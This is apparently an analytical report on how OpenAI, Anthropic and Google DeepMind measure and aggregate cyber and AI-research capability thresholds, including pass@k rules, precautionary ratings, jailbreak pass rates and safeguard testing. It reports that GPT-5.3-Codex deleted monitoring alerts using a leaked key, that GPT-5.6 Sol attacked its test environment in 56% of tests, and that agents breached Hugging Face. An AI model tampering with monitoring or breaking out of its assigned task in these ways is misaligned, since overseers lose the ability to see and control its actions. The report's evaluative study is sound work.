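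The range results are even harder to recalculate because the card does not give the number of successful runs for each scenario. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, or 80%. Its mean solve rate could be anywhere from 5%, if it succeeded only once on each of those 12, to 80%, if it succeeded in every run on them. If a pass required success in at least half the runs, its score could be anywhere from 0 to 80%.

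A model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 runs, so a model with a 10% solve rate has an 81% chance of passing. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.3-Codex is the first model it has seen "reliably" coordinate an attack over an unstable connection, in a scenario called Medium Command and Control. The pass alone does not show that the model is reliable. A model that fails all 16 runs could still be able to solve the scenario, because 16 failures are compatible with a solve rate of up to 17% at 95% confidence.

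OpenAI also counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a model trained to decline dangerous requests can score low on tasks it is able to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains an example from biology. Astra answered 63% of 60 questions about laboratory work correctly, which was below the indicative threshold of 80%. With refusals counted as correct, its score was 90%. That put Astra above the threshold on three of the four tests for High biological capability instead of two, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution.

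### Results from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

The CTF scores of OpenAI's models rose quickly in 2025. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI still placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High, so a high CTF score was not enough for a model to be rated High.

| Model | Published results | Cyber level | Obstacle to comparison |
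|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | CTF 27% | Below High | OpenAI had rebuilt its CTF set in July |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | CTF 76%, range 60% | Below High | First model trained to work past its context limit, so it could sustain longer runs |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Range 47% | Below High | OpenAI ran only 11 of the 15 scenarios |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | CVE-Bench 87%, range 53% | Below High | One range scenario had an unintended flaw |
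| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | CVE-Bench 90%, range 80% | High, as a precaution | OpenAI had repaired that scenario |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Below Astra on 20 recent browser flaws | High | Different benchmark |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | ExploitBench 100%, ExploitGym 42.4% | Critical | Different benchmarks, and advanced cyber access switched on for OpenAI's published results |

The ExploitGym figure comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the professional CTF challenges, so a better CTF result does not explain its higher cyber level.

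The range figures for the first four models to have them are all based on the February 2026 list of 15 scenarios, four of which were new. On the 11 older scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max nine, GPT-5.2-Codex eight and GPT-5.2-thinking seven. GPT-5.3-Codex beat GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by three scenarios overall, and two of that three-scenario lead came from the new ones. The published 47% for GPT-5.2-thinking counts the four scenarios it never attempted as failures. Without them, its score is 64%.

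The card is also inconsistent about the scenario Leaked Token. Its table lists only GPT-5.2-Codex as passing, but its text lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max instead. The published totals match the table. OpenAI found an unintended weakness in this scenario around the release of GPT-5.2-Codex and later removed it, so GPT-5.2-Codex may have passed by an easier route than was available to GPT-5.3-Codex.

### GPT-5.3-Codex as a precautionary High

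GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach OpenAI's cut-offs on all three benchmarks. OpenAI considers this necessary for High, so missing a cut-off helped it rule out High for earlier models. But OpenAI does not consider reaching all three sufficient. CTF challenges follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the range has no defences or monitoring comparable to a hardened target's.

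OpenAI calls the cut-offs "canary thresholds", and they serve as alerts. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of High capability, but it treated the model as High because it could no longer rule this out. Passing the three benchmarks was therefore enough to trigger the duties.

The aggregation rules still mattered, because a model that misses one cut-off can be cleared. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the consistency required for High, which it assesses with CVE-Bench. If the CVE-Bench score was decisive, the cut-off was above 87% and no higher than 90%, and three runs out of 102 separated the two models. Chance could easily explain that gap, since the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 percentage points even if all the runs were independent. OpenAI may have relied on other evidence of consistency, such as behaviour on the range, but the card's text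 gives no cut-off for any of the three benchmarks.

Requiring all three also makes the test more likely to miss a dangerous model. If each benchmark had a 90% chance of detecting such a model, and their errors were independent, all three would detect it only 73% of the time. A model can meet the definition of High by either of two routes, carrying out whole attacks or finding and exploiting flaws, but OpenAI's trigger requires all three skills. OpenAI's reason is that past incidents by either route needed all three. But those incidents involved human attackers, and software that can retry easily may need less consistency than those attackers did.

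Some of the evidence suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex was below High. Irregular found that its average success rates were 86% on simulated network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and 53% on evading defences. The older GPT-5.2-thinking had scored 100%, 80% and 53%, though with different agent software. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of attacks with many stages. These results show no clear advance on the older model, whereas OpenAI's range score had risen from 47% to 80%. Besides using different tasks, the two companies scored them differently, as Irregular averaged over runs while OpenAI counted a scenario as passed after one success.

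The model also found solutions that OpenAI had not planned. In a scenario about evading security software, it set off too many alerts to finish. It then found a key in a log, used it to get into the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and captured the flag. OpenAI removed the key, and the model failed the repaired scenario. Counting the original success would have raised the range score from 80% to 87%. OpenAI described the method as realistic, and an attacker who can delete alerts is dangerous even if the test's designers did not intend that solution.

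OpenAI released the model with the safeguards that High requires, including training it to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring, and identity checks for people who often use its riskier cyber functions. The framework's table also requires safeguards against misbehaviour for large-scale internal deployment of a High cyber model. In the card, OpenAI called this wording ambiguous and said it had meant the requirement to apply only if the model can also carry out a long series of actions without human direction (long-range autonomy).

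OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence of such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but also no robust tests or cut-offs for it. It therefore used opposite standards of proof for the two abilities. The duty applied for hacking ability because OpenAI could not rule it out, but did not apply for autonomy because OpenAI had not found it.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this to internal evaluations from the previous few days and to expert assessments, but gives no scores, run counts or cut-offs. Outsiders could not tell whether Astra had passed a set of alert thresholds, as GPT-5.3-Codex had, or whether the expert assessments had been decisive.

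The announcement still led OpenAI to pause internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and to begin monitoring every use of the model with tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI also described a two-week pause in some training, begun after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident.

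Some training and testing of Astra continued, so this was not a complete halt. The framework calls for extra safeguards during development if OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, and this requirement applied in August. Whether the framework also required a halt depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching Critical, and on when OpenAI finished specifying its Critical standard. OpenAI was the judge of both. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the rewriting was still under way.

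OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical, and this time it described the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the material in training, so it built a test from 20 newer serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while producing far less text. It also found two unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

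Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. For the browser, it built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

The expert tests support the designation better than the perfect score does, because the Critical definition concerns unknown flaws, while ExploitBench uses known ones. A confirmed exploit also proves that the model can produce one, whatever its solve rate. OpenAI based its conclusion on all the evidence together and did not present any benchmark result as necessary or sufficient.

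OpenAI had to use judgement for the rest of the definition, which requires exploits of all severity levels in many critical systems. The announcement describes successes against one browser, one operating system and V8, which is a browser component. OpenAI also paraphrased "without human intervention" as working without a person guiding each step, which allows some human help. A stricter reader could accept every result and still doubt that Astra met the full definition.

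The CVE-Bench recalculation cannot be repeated here because OpenAI's announcement omits the number of runs behind the 100% score and the aggregation rule. If 100% was the mean solve rate, the score would be the same under any rule, but if one success per task was enough, the mean could be much lower. For the 20 recent flaws, OpenAI compares the two models without giving their success rates.

UK AISI's Zero Energy results provide outside evidence for OpenAI's view that Astra was much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. They appeared in December, three months after OpenAI released Astra.

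### Counting failures of the safeguards

OpenAI can still release a model at either level if it judges that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Tests of those safeguards have the same problem with rare events, but here a success means that an attacker got past the safeguards. For GPT-5.3-Codex, UK AISI spent about ten hours developing a jailbreak that worked on many different requests. Its pass@200 was 0.778, meaning that 200 attempts were enough to get a prohibited answer to about 78% of the requests. If all requests were equally difficult and attempts were independent, a single attempt would succeed only about 0.75% of the time.

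On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made 20 independent attempts, each with a 91.5% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one answer would be 83%. The real risk may be much lower, because these prompts are unusually difficult and OpenAI has other safeguards that block requests or responses. For another set of tests, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving harmful help in every one of a fixed number of attacks, which is a better measure when an attacker can keep trying.

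OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The announcement does not give the number of tests, so readers cannot calculate an upper limit on Astra's rate. OpenAI later added to its system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

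### Arguments about precautionary designation

The main argument for precaution is that tests can miss ability. The framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after 50 million tokens or more. A developer that waited for proof might release a dangerous model before anyone had tested it for long enough.

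Precaution also starts the safeguards earlier. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra 25 days before it concluded that the model was Critical. If it had waited, it would have spent those weeks developing a model with these abilities under weaker controls.

The safeguards can also hinder legitimate users. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor on deliberately difficult examples, only 24% of the responses it flagged were harmful or high-risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. These disruptions are easier to accept for a model like Astra, which has demonstrated attacks on hardened software, than for GPT-5.3-Codex, whose ability remained uncertain.

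A more serious objection is that outsiders cannot check whether a model has reached a threshold when no score settles the question. Without knowing the cut-offs and how the Safety Advisory Group weighed the other evidence, they cannot show that OpenAI should have acted on GPT-5.2-Codex, or that it need not have acted on GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI makes this judgement itself, and it has a commercial interest in not delaying releases. Its two precautionary decisions went against that interest, but they do not show how it would treat a model that narrowly missed a cut-off.

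OpenAI could answer much of this objection while still relying on expert judgement. It already publishes indicative numerical thresholds for biology. It could do the same for its cyber benchmarks, and also publish the number of successful runs on each task. Outsiders could then check whether a model had met the conditions OpenAI considers necessary, and whether a different aggregation rule would have changed the result.

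## Anthropic's numerical cut-offs and its cyber decisions

OpenAI has not published the cut-offs behind its cyber levels. Anthropic has published a complete cut-off, with a score, a number of runs and an aggregation rule, but for software engineering rather than hacking. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets capability thresholds and links them to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), graded sets of protections against theft and misuse. In the version that applied until February 2026, a model reached the AI research threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. A model reached an earlier checkpoint if it could complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached that checkpoint.

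### A 50% cut-off on software repairs

Anthropic tests for the checkpoint with part of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects on GitHub. The model gets the bug report and the code and writes a fix, which automatic tests then check. Anthropic uses only the tasks estimated to take a person more than an hour. A model reaches the cut-off if it solves more than 50% of them, averaged over ten runs per task.

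The results for three Opus models come from Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models, its addendum for Opus 4.1 and its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5.

| Model | Tasks | Average solved | Score | Tasks below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42 | 16.6 | 39.5% | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42 | 18.4 | 43.8% | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | 21 | 46.7% | 1.5 |

The addendum compares Opus 4.1's 18.4 with Opus 4's 16.6 out of 42, so its percentage assumes the same set of tasks.

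Opus 4.5 had about 210 successes in 450 runs, and 226 would have passed. The card gives no error bar and no results for individual tasks. If every task had the same solve rate, the standard error would be 2.4 percentage points, the largest it could be with independent runs. A model with a true average of 50% would then score 46.7% or less about 9% of the time, so the result would not rule out, at 95% confidence, that Opus 4.5 was at the cut-off. If the model instead always solved 15 tasks, never solved another 15 and solved the rest 40% of the time, the standard error would be only 1.3 points, small enough to rule that out.

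The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. If the 45 tasks are treated as a sample of long software repairs in general, the standard error in the second case is about 6 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 34% to 59%. Anthropic also enlarged the set between models. If the 45 tasks include the earlier 42, Opus 4.5 solved at most 21 of those 42 on average, so its score on them would not exceed 50% either.

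Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model saved during training, and many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If Opus 4.5's score was selected this way, the model's true average was probably a little further below the cut-off than the reported score.

The average score is a poor match for the written capability threshold, which requires a model to "reliably complete a majority" of two-to-eight-hour tasks. A model that solved 23 of the 45 tasks in nine runs out of ten, and never solved the others, would reliably complete a majority of the tasks but average only 46%. Opus 4.5's published score is consistent with this pattern.

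If one success were enough to count a task as solved, Opus 4.5 would almost certainly have reached the cut-off. It would have stayed below only if all 210 of its successes came from at most 22 tasks, which it would have had to solve about 95% of the time while never solving the other 23. If a third of the tasks had mixed results, as METR found for a GPT-5 agent on tasks of about two hours, Opus 4.5 would have solved at least 23 tasks once and passed. Opus 4.1 would have stayed below only if it solved 21 tasks about 88% of the time and the rest never. For Opus 4, the first of the three models, that rate is 79%, so even it might have passed.

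Passing the cut-off would not have changed Anthropic's duties, because all three models already had ASL-3 protections. The cut-off mainly determined whether Anthropic could still use the benchmark as evidence that a model lacked the ability.

### Best runs and average runs in the same assessment

Anthropic's other tests of software and research ability used different rules for combining results. In a task designed by METR, the model writes a program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file, and a run succeeds if the program scores at least 80% on a standard accuracy measure. Anthropic set the cut-off at success in 20% of runs and reported that Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 (33%) and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29 (28%). Both models' median scores were below 80%, so neither would have passed a rule requiring success in more than half the runs.

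A low cut-off makes sense for a test meant to rule out an ability. After both models passed the cut-off, Anthropic declared the task saturated, meaning models did too well on it for it to be useful, and stopped accepting it as evidence that a model was below the checkpoint.

In one task for AI R&D-4, the model had to build software that helps a weaker model do better at a text-based exercise. Opus 4.5's mean score was below the cut-off of 0.9, but its best run scored 0.975, and Anthropic counted the cut-off as crossed. In another task, about speeding up the training of a small language model, Anthropic applied the cut-off to the average instead.

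Anthropic gave partial credit on a separate set of research tasks and combined the results in a weighted average. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 against a cut-off of 0.6. Under Anthropic's stated rule, a score above the cut-off required closer scrutiny but did not mean that the model had reached AI R&D-4. Anthropic therefore had to base its decision largely on other evidence.

### No formal threshold for cyber

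Hacking has no equivalent of the 50% cut-off. In all four Opus system cards from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, Anthropic stated that the RSP had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities at any safety level. It published the last of these, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, while version 2.2 of the policy was still in force.

According to Anthropic's public log of changes, version 2.2 differed from 2.1 only in a footnote about insiders who might steal a model, so 2.1 had no cyber threshold either. The changes from 2.0 to 2.1 concerned weapons and AI research. The log's entries for version 1.0 (2023), the complete rewrite in version 3.0 (February 2026) and the updates up to 3.3 (May 2026) include no cyber threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published two days after version 3.3 took effect, lists the RSP evaluations as covering chemical and biological weapons, AI research and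 misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, after the log's May update.

In November 2025, Anthropic explained why its RSP made no commitment on cyberattacks. The RSP concerned catastrophes, which it defined as single incidents causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. No past cyberattack had done that much harm, and Anthropic was not certain enough that a future one could. It continued to test models and add safeguards without the commitment. OpenAI uses a similar scale of harm but has set two cyber levels.

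This reasoning is weak because a policy built around a "single incident" could entirely miss the harm from many smaller attacks. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic put the direct costs of cyberattacks at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and named a large increase in small attacks as one of its main concerns. If AI raised a $1 trillion total by 20%, the extra damage would be $200 billion a year, even if no single attack came close to the definition of a catastrophe.

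### Cybench results under different values of k

Anthropic measured hacking ability with its own challenges and with Cybench, the benchmark of 40 CTF challenges described earlier. It did not always use the same number of attempts.

| Model | Cybench result | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, in its own card | 22 of 39 (56%) | pass@30 |
| Opus 4, in the Opus 4.1 addendum | 16 of 35 (46%) | pass@30 |
| Opus 4.1 | 18 of 35 (51%) | pass@30 |
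| Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | pass@1 |
| Opus 4.5 | 82% | pass@1 |
| Opus 4.6 | About 100% | pass@30 |

Opus 4.5 scored 26 points higher than Opus 4 despite having one attempt per task instead of 30, so the real improvement was more than 26 points. The further rise to about 100% for Opus 4.6 could be due entirely to the return to 30 attempts.

The two results for Opus 4 are inconsistent. Any 35 of the 40 challenges leave out at most five of the 39 in the first test. They should therefore include at least 17 of the 22 that the model solved, but Anthropic reported 16. The tasks or test conditions may have changed, or the model may have failed all 30 attempts at a task it had solved before. A model that solves a task on 3% of attempts will fail 30 times in a row 40% of the time.

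Anthropic's explanations of its tests suggest that one value of k does not suit every skill. Anthropic thinks a moderate success rate may be enough for attacks on websites, which attackers can copy and practise on. It thinks consistent success is probably the minimum needed for attacks on insecure software on a remote server. But it used pass@30 for the whole suite. Opus 4 solved five of the nine remote-server challenges, and a pass@30 result cannot show whether it could do so consistently.

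In biology, unlike in cyber, Anthropic used the mean score rather than counting any success. On a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, Opus 4 had a mean score of 0.45, but scored 0.81 when only the best of 30 answers to each question counted. Anthropic considered the mean more faithful because an attacker could not tell which answers were correct. The same reasoning supports counting any success in hacking, where attackers can usually tell whether an attempt worked.

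In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its current cyber evaluations, and that these evaluations could no longer track progress or give a useful signal about future models. It cited the Cybench result and a pass@1 score of 66% on CyberGym, another hacking benchmark. Internal testing had also shown abilities that Anthropic had expected to appear later.

A pass@30 score of 100% is weak evidence that a benchmark can no longer measure improvement. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30, so it can score close to 100% while failing most of its attempts. Cybench was probably close to saturated anyway, as Opus 4.5 had already scored 82% with single attempts. CyberGym still had room for higher scores, as Anthropic's next major model scored 83% on it.

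### The decision to withhold Mythos Preview

That model was Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make it generally available because of the model's large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. According to *Overview*, an online summary of the model's system card, Anthropic made this decision because of the model's cyber ability, not because the RSP required it.

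Mythos Preview solved all of Cybench, but Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released, had also done so, at least with 30 attempts. The more important evidence came from real software. *Section 3*, from the same online summary, reports that Mythos Preview could find previously unknown flaws in open-source and closed-source programs and write working exploits for them with minimal human guidance. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish one of UK AISI's simulated networks.

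The research organisation Epoch AI found that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits. Changing the aggregation rule does little to separate two models that solve nearly every task. Harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym revealed the gap.

The decision was therefore a judgement, as no written rule triggered it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, defended it in *Claude Mythos*, arguing that general access would have given attackers access to previously unknown flaws in essentially all software, including every major operating system and browser. His claim goes further than the published tests, but a model that writes working exploits for real programs is dangerous even if it succeeds only occasionally.

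Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release against its commercial interest, though no rule required it to. A fixed trigger based on Cybench would have done worse, because it could not have distinguished Mythos Preview from a model Anthropic considered safe to release. But the decision set no standard for later decisions, so outsiders could not tell how much less capable a model would have to be, or how strong its safeguards, for Anthropic to release it generally.

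### Surveys, comparisons and risk reports

Anthropic did have a written threshold for AI research, AI R&D-4, but its automated tests could no longer show that models were below it, so it surveyed its own staff. Eighteen employees, mostly recruited from the heaviest internal users of its programming tool Claude Code, each spent more than two hours testing Opus 4.5 on their own work. Anthropic would treat the survey as showing that Opus 4.5 was below the threshold if fewer than half thought the model could fully automate a junior researcher's job and the median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold.

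None of the 18 thought the model had reached the threshold, although two described it as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. The median estimate was a 100% improvement in productivity (a doubling), which is below the cut-off, while the mean was 220% (3.2 times the original productivity), which is above it. Survey results also depend on the aggregation rule, and here using the median instead of the mean meant that the productivity condition was not met.

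None of the 16 people surveyed about Opus 4.6 thought it could automate the job with existing or near-future tools. But some thought it could already do so with sufficiently powerful scaffolding, and in one automated test an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance. The respondents are worth asking because they know the job well, but they work for the company whose duties depend on the answer, and their judgements are harder for outsiders to check than a test score.

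Anthropic gave two main reasons for relying on judgement. First, the benchmarks consist of short, well-defined tasks, while a researcher has to work with colleagues and pursue a goal over weeks. Second, building a representative set of longer tasks might cost more and work less well than observing how models affect Anthropic's own research. The individual cut-offs, which Anthropic had never treated as decisive, are reference points for the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive. These two make the final decision after an internal team has criticised the evidence.

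A model at Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold requires ASL-3 security and a written case that the risk from misaligned goals is acceptable. Opus 4.5 had the security but had received only a preliminary alignment audit. Because Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold, it did not have to write the full case. To avoid some borderline decisions in future, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report to the AI R&D-4 standard for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached the threshold. It published the first report under this promise, for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, and acknowledged that its assessments had become more subjective than it would like.

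Version 3.0 of the RSP extended this approach with Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all of Anthropic's deployed models. Version 3.2 gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside review of these reports and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Outside review could make judgements easier to challenge if the reviewers see the evidence as well as the conclusion.

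Comparison with earlier models has also become more important. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 began its RSP findings by stating that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. Comparison saves work when a new model is clearly weaker, but it is riskier when each model is slightly stronger than the last, because a series of small improvements can cross a threshold without any one looking important. Anthropic cited this risk as a reason not to rely on one of its biology tests to rule out a dangerous ability.

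### Changing a cut-off as models approach it

The objection to this is that a threshold stops constraining a developer who can change the test when a model comes close. The incentives that led Koessler and colleagues to recommend setting limits beforehand apply equally to a company that revises a cut-off.

Anthropic's clearest revision of a cut-off concerned biology. In one trial, experts wrote instructions for reconstructing a virus with a model's help, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Fewer failures meant the model was more helpful, and Anthropic had registered an average below 4.5 as an important sign of increasing capability. The average was 8.4 with Opus 4 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic lowered the cut-off to 1.8 after further analysis and consultation with experts, because it thought the new figure better reflected how hard it is to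 turn written instructions into laboratory work. The average with Opus 4.6 was 6.6, which is above both cut-offs.

The change did not alter any verdict, but Opus 4.5 had come within 1.1 failures of the old cut-off and was 3.8 failures from the new one. The averages are only roughly comparable, because participants had between two and four days depending on the round. Anthropic's reason for the change may be sound, but a company that wanted to avoid triggering a cut-off could give the same reason.

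Replacing a saturated test is easier to defend, because passing a test designed to rule out an ability does not show that a model is dangerous. Keeping the old test as the only trigger could impose heavy safeguards on a model that cannot do the harmful task. Replacement becomes a problem when the developer keeps retiring tests and never has to act on any of them.

According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*, an online guide, version 3.0 dropped the original policy's commitment to pause development. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it considered this appropriate. Even if a capability threshold and its cut-off stay the same, crossing the threshold has weaker consequences when a pause is optional than when it is required.

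A policy could state in advance that when a model saturates a test, the duty tied to its threshold applies by default until a harder test, with its own cut-off and number of runs, shows that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic came close to this when it promised to write sabotage reports without first deciding whether a model had reached AI R&D-4. It made no comparable promise for cyber. Opus 4.6 saturated the cyber benchmarks two months before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview.

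## Early-warning lines at Google DeepMind and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Google DeepMind uses two cut-offs for hacking ability. Google assesses a model more closely if it reaches the lower one, the alert threshold, and requires safeguards at the higher one, the capability threshold. Shanghai AI Laboratory similarly uses a yellow line and a red line. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' policies specify when a model's cyber ability may call for further assessment, stronger safeguards or both. With two lines, a developer can respond to a doubtful result with more testing before it restricts the model.

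### What the gap absorbs and how wide it must be

Suppose a benchmark has 12 hard tasks and counts a task as solved after one success. The alert threshold is five solved tasks and the capability threshold is ten. A model always solves four of the tasks, solves each of another four in 1% of runs, and never solves the rest. Its chance of reaching the alert threshold is 33% with 10 runs per task and 98% with 100. It cannot reach the capability threshold because it can solve only eight tasks. The number of runs therefore affects whether the developer takes a closer look, but not whether it has to restrict the model.

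The gap also has to allow for the possibility that a test understates what a model can do, or that the next model is much better. It needs to be at least as wide as the progress developers expect before the next test, plus the progress they expect while they prepare safeguards, plus the measurement error.

Suppose the capability threshold is a score of 80 out of 100 and scores rise by 3 points a month. The developer tests every four months, needs two months to prepare safeguards, and allows 6 points for error. The alert threshold should then be 3 × (4 + 2) + 6 = 24 points below the capability threshold, at 56. If progress doubles to 6 points a month, the developer has to either lower the alert threshold to 38 or keep it at 56 and test every month.

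This calculation fails if a model improves in one large jump. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that general capabilities do not jump far when developers add computing power and research effort gradually. It does not assume the same about progress per month, which could speed up greatly if AI takes over AI research. A developer relying on this assumption would do better to test after each fixed increase in training compute than after a fixed number of months.

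A wider gap is safer, but more models will reach the alert threshold while still far from dangerous. If every new model sets off the alert, it no longer helps the developer decide which ones need attention.

### Google's cyber level

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The one for hacking is "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it if it helps attackers with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google gives no figure for how much help is enough, and no success rate.

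Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, for risks of significant but not severe harm. These levels cover threats such as biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight. Google has not set one for hacking, where the alert threshold is therefore the only formal line below the critical level.

Google defines an alert threshold as one set "marginally earlier" than the critical level, because a model could reach that level before the next full assessment. The threshold may depend on test results, expert assessments and other information. Google can test more often or move the threshold if progress is too fast for the existing gap between the threshold and the critical level, but it gives no minimum size for that gap.

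When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. If Google concludes that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may instead update the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was too low to be useful, but it also lets a company change the threshold after a model has reached it.

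Google has stronger duties at the critical level. Before releasing the model outside the company, it must judge the remaining risk acceptable and support that judgment with a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are adequate. Google also recommends security strong enough to resist insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. It does not require a safety case for internal use or further development of a model with dangerous hacking ability. At OpenAI's Critical level, by contrast, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

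Google may also consider whether other companies already offer similarly capable models with weaker protections, since its release would then add less risk. The Frontier Risk newsletter's article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the Tracked Capability Levels and the stronger security standard, but criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement and lacking external accountability.

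### Fifty challenges derived from real attacks

Google's main evidence on hacking comes from a benchmark of 50 challenges, which Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. To build it, they started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, and from reports on major past incidents. They looked for attacks that were common, did serious harm and were likely to become easier with AI.

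From these they chose seven typical attack chains, although the main text names only six: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, database injection and attacks on unknown flaws. They divided each chain into the seven stages of a standard model used by defenders, from scouting the target to achieving the attacker's goal.

Next they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take human attackers the most time, labour or expertise, or that limit how many targets they can attack. A model that removes a bottleneck could enable many more people to carry out the whole attack, whereas slightly speeding up an easy stage changes little. Rodriguez and colleagues compare their method to measuring inflation, where statisticians track the price of a representative basket of goods. Their basket contains attacks, and they ask how much AI reduces the cost of those attacks.

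The challenges test the bottleneck skills, and outside organisations helped write them. All are new, so a model cannot have memorised published solutions. Some require the model to find and exploit a flaw in a single service, some to avoid detection, and some to move through a small network. The paper describes 32 representative challenges and treats the other 18 as variants of them, so the set contains fewer than 50 independent tests.

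| Grade | Challenges | What a solution requires | Solved by Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman | 2 | Following simple instructions | 2 |
| Easy | 8 | Exploiting a common flaw that is not well hidden | 6 |
| Medium | 28 | Several steps, such as combining flaws | 4 |
| Hard | 12 | Combining different kinds of insight, with substantial programming | 0 |

Experts assigned the grades and checked them against public challenges. Unlike Cybench's first-solve times, these grades do not come from measurements of human performance.

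The model in the last column, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 12 of the 50 challenges (24%) but succeeded in only 209 of 1,270 runs (16%). Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could neither carry out a complete attack nor help significantly with a high-impact one.

Their results also show how easily a report can omit a rare solve. According to the text, the model solved no hard challenges, but a table of successful challenges includes one graded hard. That challenge required the model to search a large file system without alerting a security program whose workings it could not see, and the model succeeded in 10% of runs. Either the grade in the table or the total in the text is wrong. If the grade is right, the model solved one hard challenge, provided that a single successful run counts as a solve.

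### One success in up to 200 attempts

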